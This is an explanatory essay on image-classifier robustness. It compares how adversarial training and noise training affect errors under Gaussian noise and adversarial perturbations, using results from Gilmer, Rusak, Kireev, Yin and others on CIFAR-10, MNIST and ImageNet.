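The estimates of intrinsic robustness for photographs ignored labels. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, argue that no real classifier would have an error set chosen only because it has few other pictures near it. If two classes form two round clusters, for instance, the set with the fewest pictures near it is at the far end of one cluster. The pictures there are the easiest to classify, while real mistakes are mostly near the border between the classes.

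To rule out such sets, they used CIFAR-10H, a collection of labels that many people gave to the CIFAR-10 test pictures. They define the label uncertainty of a picture as

1 − (share of people who chose the official label) + (largest share for any other label).

One measure of how far people's labels differ from a picture's official label is 0 if everyone agrees with the official label, 0.8 if people split 60 to 40 in its favour, and 2 if everyone chooses the same other label. The average is below 0.1 over all test pictures, but between 0.17 and 0.23 for the pictures that leading robust networks get wrong, so networks tend to fail on pictures that people find ambiguous.

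Zhang and Evans therefore repeated the search but accepted only error sets with an average uncertainty of at least 0.17. For an error rate of 8% and ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, this lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy from 90% to 82%. The best network at the time, which misclassified about 8% of clean pictures, reached 66%. Taking labels into account closed a third of the gap between the estimated limit and that network's robust accuracy.

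The remaining 16-point gap is still large, and the true gap may be larger because Zhang and Evans built their ℓ∞ error sets from boxes, which had previously made CIFAR-10 look more concentrated than it is.

They suggest that ambiguous pictures may explain more of robust networks' vulnerability than concentration does. Their last experiment gives this only modest support. When they let a robust network skip the 2% of pictures with an uncertainty above 0.7, its accuracy under attack rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. That is nearly the most that skipping 2% could achieve, but the network still misclassifies almost 40% of the remaining pictures under attack. The uncertainty scores also cover only the original photographs, so we can't use them to learn which labels people would give after an attack.

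### The size of an invisible change

A natural standard for robustness is that a classifier should never change its answer because of a change people can't see. Gilmer and colleagues treat an ℓ2 distance of 5 as almost invisible on ImageNet, based on a search in their appendix. At each of several distances from a photograph, they looked for the picture that least resembled the original according to SSIM, a formula for visual similarity.

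They calculated that, to keep errors that far away, a network would need an error rate below 10⁻¹⁵ under noise with σ = 0.6, which has a typical length of 233. The half-space formula gives about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷. After training on noise of this strength, their own network mislabelled 40% of the noisy test pictures.

An error rate below 10⁻¹⁵ is too small to confirm by counting mistakes. To be 95% confident of it, we would need about 3 × 10¹⁵ noisy copies without a single error, which would take 95 years at a million copies a second. The noise would also have to leave the correct label unchanged in all but one copy in 10¹⁵. The evidence that people's judgements are stable covers changes only up to length 30, which is about an eighth of the length of this noise.

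Suppose instead that people give a different answer for one noisy copy in a thousand at σ = 0.6, which seems optimistic. A classifier that always agreed with people would then have a noise error rate of 0.1% if we count any answer other than the original label as an error. The half-space formula would put its nearest error only 1.85 from the clean photograph. But people can hardly see a change of that size, so they and the classifier would keep their answer. The classifier's boundary must therefore leave more room around the clean photograph than a flat boundary with the same error rate would.

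This argument relies on a guess, the one-in-a-thousand figure, and on SSIM, which may miss changes that people would notice. If the argument is right, human vision is itself an exception to the half-space model, and a network could meet the perceptual standard without being almost perfect in heavy noise. Gilmer and his co-authors allow for this, since they say a robust network must either be almost perfect in such noise or depart significantly from the linear model. The isoperimetric theorem would still put half of the noisy copies within 1.85 of a picture that people label differently, but this would not be a failure of vision, because those copies are already hard to read.

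Invisibility is also a low standard, because people still recognise an object after many obvious changes. Gilmer and colleagues altered a picture so that it still resembled the original but was further from it in ℓ2 than an unrelated test photograph. No limit on ℓ2 distance can include that picture and exclude the pineapple at a distance of 19. Tramèr and colleagues proved that the problem is general. Anyone with a distance measure that always placed pictures with the same true label closer together than pictures with different labels could classify every picture correctly by finding its nearest labelled example.

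## What happens to adversarial errors when errors under noise are reduced

The strong reading holds that adversarial errors have no source other than error under noise. If so, they must move farther from the input as a network makes fewer errors under noise. By the half-space formula, a network that learns to tolerate twice as much noise should have its nearest errors twice as far away.

The middle reading predicts only that both kinds of error usually fall together, because a shared cause can affect them by different amounts. If networks fail because they rely on non-robust features, reducing errors under noise may or may not reduce adversarial errors. Training on noisy pictures might teach a network to stop using faint patterns, as Ilyas and colleagues expected, or it might teach the network to discount the noise and keep using those patterns in clean pictures. Both outcomes are also possible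 if superposition is the cause, since a network could learn to suppress interference from noise but not from attacks.

If errors under noise become rarer while adversarial errors stay where they are, the adversarial errors may end up closer to the input than the noise error rate suggests, which would also count against the modest reading.

### Training on noise and training on attacks

In Gilmer and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, noise training and adversarial training both raised the noise level a network could tolerate and moved the nearest errors further from clean images. On pictures with shot noise, the grain that appears in poor light, accuracy was 59.3% for the ordinary network, 82.8% for the adversarially trained one, and 91.8% for one trained on noise of up to σ = 0.1. Noise training also made networks moderately more accurate under attack, though less so than adversarial training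 did.

These results fit the middle reading well but the strong reading less well, because noise training had the larger effect on noise tolerance and adversarial training had the larger effect on distance. If the distance depended only on errors under noise, the same method should have had the larger effect on both.

A defender of the strong reading can answer that nobody has removed the errors under noise. When Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on noise of σ = 0.15, it labelled 99.9% of noisy training pictures correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test pictures. The gap between training and test accuracy widened with the noise, from 4 percentage points at σ = 0.00625 to 37 at σ = 0.25. On ImageNet, the network could not fit even the training pictures. At σ = 0.4 it labelled 78.3% of them correctly, compared with 65.2% of test pictures.

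With an error rate of 22.5%, the network still makes many errors under noise. If the boundary were flat, keeping the nearest error at a distance of 1 would require an error rate of about one in 76 billion at σ = 0.15. These experiments therefore show what happens when errors under noise become somewhat rarer. The strong reading's boldest prediction, about a network that makes no such errors, remains untested.

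Comparing training and test pictures would test the half-space formula more sharply. The formula gives a distance to the nearest error of 0.46 for a picture with an error rate of 0.1% at σ = 0.15, and 0.11 for one with an error rate of 22.5%. If the formula holds, the same network's errors should typically be several times further from the training pictures than from the test pictures. Gilmer and his co-authors plotted distances only for test pictures.

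### The digit network that became worse in noise

The clearest exception is the adversarially trained MNIST network, which resists small ℓ∞ changes but is less accurate than an ordinary network in Gaussian noise (78.2% against 96.9% at σ = 0.3) and in pepper noise, which turns random pixels black (27.5% against 81.4%). It is more accurate on only one of the four kinds of random change that Gilmer and colleagues tried, a random warp (93.2% against 89.5%).

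They explain the exception by thresholding. Almost every pixel in an MNIST digit is close to black or white, so a network can treat everything below some brightness as black and everything above it as white. If the threshold is halfway, an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 can't push a black or white pixel across it, and thresholding removes the attacker's changes completely. Gaussian noise has no such limit, and at σ = 0.3 it pushes about 37 of the 784 pixels across, turning black to white or white to black.

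This explanation is convincing, and it limits how far the exception extends, since thresholding would destroy the many intermediate values in photographs. But the strong reading still has to be given up, because this network became more resistant to attack while making more errors under noise. A lower error rate under noise is therefore not necessary for adversarial robustness. Robustness to noise and robustness to attack can still be said to rise together as long as the boundary stays roughly flat, which this network's does not.

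The exception also seems to depend on the threat model. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) tested the same network on digits with impulse noise, which sets random pixels to extreme values. Its accuracy was 55%, while an ordinary network of the same design reached 96%. Another MNIST network, trained on ℓ2 attacks, reached 97%, one point more than its ordinary counterpart. An ℓ2 attacker can change a few pixels by a large amount, so a threshold gives much less protection.

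On MNIST, a network trained to make fewer errors in noise also resisted attacks better. When Rusak and colleagues trained a network on digits with Gaussian noise, its accuracy rose from 73.2% to 89.2% under ℓ2 attacks of up to 1.5, and from 55.8% to 73.6% under ℓ∞ attacks of up to 0.1. However, greater resistance to attack did not always come with fewer errors in noise on this dataset.

### Defences that improved neither

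Many early defences altered a picture before the network classified it, for example by compressing it as a JPEG, removing noise or resizing it at random. They seemed to work because they hid the gradient that attacks follow, and better attacks later defeated them. Gilmer and colleagues tested several of these defences on ImageNet pictures with Gaussian noise and found that they did not reduce errors there either.

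This supports a correlation between the two kinds of error. The defences had not moved the boundary away from the pictures, so neither measure changed. But we would expect the same result whenever both kinds of error depend on the boundary's position, even if that position is due to non-robust features or superposition. Accuracy in noise is still an easy and useful check on a new defence, though it can mislead. The MNIST network would fail the check despite its resistance to small changes, and a network trained only on noise would pass with only a moderate gain against attacks.

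### Separating the two on ImageNet

Rusak and colleagues provide the most informative comparison on photographs, because they measured robustness to both noise and adversarial perturbations in the same ResNet-50 networks. They fine-tuned one network on an equal mix of clean pictures and pictures with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5. They trained another on noise from a generator network, which was itself trained to maximize the classifier's errors but could only generate noise independently for each pixel. They also tested a network that other researchers had adversarially trained.

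| Training | Clean pictures | Gaussian noise | ℓ2 attack, limit 0.12 | ℓ∞ attack, limit 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2% | 29.3% | 41.1% | 18.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 75.3% | 58% | 49.0% | 28.1% |
| Most confusing noise | 75.7% | 65% | 50.1% | 28.6% |
| Adversarial | 60.5% | 20.5% | 58.1% | 58.5% |

The Gaussian noise column averages five noise levels, from σ = 0.08 to 0.38. The ℓ∞ limit is about a quarter of the smallest step between pixel values in an 8-bit image.

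Noise training doubled accuracy in noise but gave a much smaller gain against attacks. The adversarially trained network lost almost no accuracy under attack, but it did worse in noise than the ordinary network. This is partly because it was less accurate on clean pictures, but it also kept a smaller share of its clean accuracy in noise, 34% compared with the ordinary network's 39%.

These figures allow a rough test of the half-space prediction that adversarial distances grow by the same factor as noise tolerance. For each test picture, Rusak and colleagues lengthened a random noise vector until the network made a mistake. The median length was 39.0 for the ordinary network, 74.8 after training on Gaussian noise and 136.7 after training on the most confusing noise, so noise tolerance rose by factors of 1.9 and 3.5. If every adversarial distance had grown by the same factors, accuracy under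 the ℓ2 attack should have risen from 41% to about 56% and 64%. It rose only to 49.0% and 50.1%, which suggests that the distances grew by factors of 1.3 to 1.5.

The tests used only one ℓ2 attack limit, so the estimate assumes that accuracy falls smoothly as the limit rises. The median noise length is also an imperfect substitute for the 1% noise level in the formula, because noise of that length makes the network fail on half of the test pictures. Neither limitation easily explains why one of the two noise-trained networks tolerates almost twice as much noise as the other but is only about one percentage point more accurate under attack.

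The adversarially trained network's poor accuracy in noise should be interpreted more cautiously, because Rusak and colleagues used the standard noisy pictures from ImageNet-C, a public collection of corrupted photographs stored as JPEG files. Gilmer and colleagues had found that one of their noise-trained networks labelled 57% of pictures correctly in the strongest Gaussian noise, but only 10% after JPEG compression, although people can hardly see the difference. The adversarially trained network's poor accuracy also doesn't contradict the isoperimetric theorem, which gives no positive distance for a picture once the network mislabels at least half of its noisy copies.

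### A test too harsh to show a moderate gain

In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019), Laugros, Caplier and Ospici concluded that the two are independent. They trained ResNet-18 networks to sort ImageNet photographs into five groups, such as birds and fish. They scored each network's robustness by dividing its accuracy on altered pictures by its accuracy on clean ones, so a score of 1 means the alteration did not reduce accuracy.

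Training one network on ten everyday image changes, including noise, blur, rotation and loss of contrast, raised its score in Gaussian noise from 0.81 to 0.96, but its score under PGD attacks rose only from 0.00 to 0.01. Its score under attacks made for a different network and transferred to this one stayed at 0.73. Adversarial training left the average score over the ten changes at about 0.85.

The score in Gaussian noise matters most here, and four kinds of adversarial training raised it from 0.81 to between 0.91 and 0.96. The average stayed level because scores for contrast, brightness and shifts of the picture fell. Adversarial robustness and robustness to noise were therefore not independent in these networks.

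The near-zero score under PGD is weaker evidence than it looks. Laugros and colleagues let the attacker change each value by between 0.005 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a picture of 224 by 224 pixels and a flat boundary facing a random direction, the boundary would have to be about 1.5 away in ℓ2 to withstand even the weakest of these attacks. The network could then misclassify at most 1% of copies of the picture with added noise of σ = 0.67. A network could therefore double or triple its distance to the nearest error without scoring any better. Rusak and colleagues used much smaller attacks, which is probably why they could detect a gain.

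### What noise training leaves undone

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) point out that noisy copies lie in a thin shell around the clean image, so noise training lowers the average loss on that shell. It guarantees nothing about the loss inside the shell. Adversarial training instead looks for the point with the highest loss anywhere within its perturbation limit.

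One experiment measured the loss of several CIFAR-10 networks as the noise increased from zero to σ = 0.1. A network trained only on pictures with noise of σ = 0.05 had adapted to that amount of noise: its loss was lowest at almost exactly that level and higher on both cleaner and noisier pictures. Making half of the training pictures clean reduced this problem and raised accuracy on a set of 15 common corruptions from 80.5% to 85.0%. A network trained on ℓ2 attacks of up to 0.1 did not have the problem.

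So a network can become good at recognising noisy pictures without an equal increase in the distance from clean pictures to their nearest errors. This could explain why adversarial distances lagged behind noise tolerance in the ResNet-50s. It also suggests the choice of noise matters. Gilmer and colleagues drew a new σ for each picture, from zero up to a maximum, so their networks also trained on weak noise, and those networks stayed close to the line that the half-space formula predicts.

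Another result from Kireev and colleagues supports the noise account. Adversarial training with changes of length 0.1 made networks more accurate on corruptions more than ten times as long. For Gaussian noise, the half-space formula explains how training against small changes in the worst direction can protect against much larger changes in random directions. If training keeps a flat boundary at least 0.1 away from a CIFAR-10 picture, noise with σ = 0.043 causes errors at most 1% of the time, even though its typical length is 2.4.

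The size of the attacks used in training may also explain why earlier studies disagreed. With an ℓ∞ limit of 1/255, adversarial training raised accuracy on the 15 corruptions from about 74.6% to 82.7%. With the usual limit of 8/255, accuracy was 73.8%, slightly below ordinary training. Kireev and colleagues attribute this to the loss of accuracy on clean pictures, which grows with the limit and eventually cancels the benefit. The network most robust to adversarial attacks is therefore not the most accurate on corrupted pictures, even if its decision boundary is further from the pictures it gets right. The gain was smaller on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where the best ℓ2 limit they found raised accuracy on corrupted pictures from 47.5% to 48.4%.

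### Fine detail as a shared cause

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, including Gilmer and Cubuk, 2019) suggests what the two kinds of training may have in common. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies carry broad changes of light and colour, and high frequencies carry fine detail. The researchers added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 pictures, each with an ℓ2 length of 4, and recorded how often three networks misclassified the results.

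The ordinary network was fragile at all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training both made networks much more robust at high frequencies and slightly less robust at the lowest. In another test, with random low-frequency noise of length 8, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as either of the other two.

Two methods with different aims made the network rely less on fine detail, which reduced both kinds of error. This is good evidence for the middle reading. It also fits the view that networks use real patterns that people ignore, since fine detail helps predict the label.

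The same shift made networks trained with either method worse at handling fog and loss of contrast, which mostly alter low frequencies. According to Gilmer and colleagues, adversarial training reduced accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% under the strongest loss of contrast, and from 76.6% to 44.2% in the thickest fog. Adversarial robustness therefore goes with robustness to noise and many kinds of blur, but not with robustness to corruption in general.

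Yin and colleagues also found that adversarial changes made for the ordinary network were spread over all frequencies, while those made for the adversarially trained network were concentrated in the low ones, much like natural pictures. Adversarial training had evidently removed many of the errors that involve fine detail and left others. The half-space formula could still hold for the remaining errors, because Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency.

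These results help explain why JPEG compression failed as a defence. It discards high-frequency detail, but an ordinary network is also fragile to changes at middle frequencies, where an attacker can still find errors.

Training on noise with the same frequencies as a corruption doesn't guarantee protection against that corruption. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves but less accurate in fog, and its accuracy in the thickest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Fog has structure beyond its frequency spectrum, so a network can learn to handle the noise without learning to handle fog.

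### When errors in noise are almost impossible to find

A network can make almost no errors at one noise level and still have adversarial examples. Webb and colleagues used their method for estimating rare failures to test an ordinary MNIST network when each pixel changes by a random amount of up to 0.1. For most of the 50 digits they examined, the error rate was too low to measure, below about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Yet when Rusak and colleagues tested another ordinary MNIST network, attacks within the same limit cut its accuracy from 99.1% to 55.8%.

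The two findings come from different networks, but a flat boundary would account for both. A flat boundary at a distance of 1.3, about the average distance at which attacks had found errors in an ordinary MNIST network, would produce an error rate of no more than about 10⁻¹⁰⁹ in this noise. This is consistent with the modest reading, but it also means that removing every error that random sampling could find at one noise level would still leave errors within an attacker's reach.

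Webb and colleagues then trained the network with a method that mathematically limits the damage from any change of up to 0.1 per pixel, and estimated its error rates during training. Errors became rarer under random changes of up to 0.2, but under random changes of up to 0.3 they began to become more common after about 20 passes through the data. A single flat boundary can't explain this, since moving it away from a digit lowers the error rate at every noise level. The boundary must have moved away from the digits while errors spread further out, a milder form of what happened in the adversarially trained MNIST network.

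### Larger comparisons and newer models

The broadest recent comparison is *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which covers 229 networks, seven datasets and ten architectures, including vision transformers. It compares adversarial training with methods designed to make a network correct on most random changes. Adversarial training improved resistance to both random changes and attacks but somewhat reduced clean accuracy. The methods designed for random changes kept clean accuracy higher but left networks less resistant to attacks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally also makes networks robust to random changes, but that training for random changes does not generally make them robust to attacks.

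Part of this asymmetry follows from the definition of robustness to random changes, which is the share of changes within a small distance of the picture that leave the answer correct. A network that withstands every change within that distance must also withstand the random ones. The reverse does not follow, especially in high dimensions, where a network can classify 99% of randomly changed pictures correctly and still have an error very close to the original.

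Some researchers accept this gap on purpose. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proposes training networks to withstand most changes rather than all, because this sacrifices less accuracy and takes less computation than adversarial training. That may be a sensible trade-off for a system that faces only accidental changes, but it offers little to anyone who expects an attacker to look for the changes the network can't withstand.

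Large pretrained models would be a harder test of the noise account. As Kireev and colleagues note, Alec Radford and others reported in 2021 that pretraining on a very large collection of captioned pictures can make a model substantially more robust to common corruptions. But *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* measured only accuracy in noise, which can't show whether the distance to adversarial errors has changed. Showing that requires both measurements from the 2019 experiment, noise tolerance and adversarial distance, for the same model and pictures.

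Finding adversarial examples in such a model would not refute the noise account. Suppose a model mislabels 1% of the noisy copies of an ImageNet photograph only when σ reaches 0.3, three times the level used in most of the 2019 examples. The half-space formula then puts the nearest error 0.70 away. Spread over the image's 150,528 values, that distance changes each value by less than half of one 8-bit step, so the change would still be invisible. Finding the nearest error at 0.70 would support the formula, while finding it at 0.2 would mean the model handled noise better without gaining the protection against attacks that the formula predicts.
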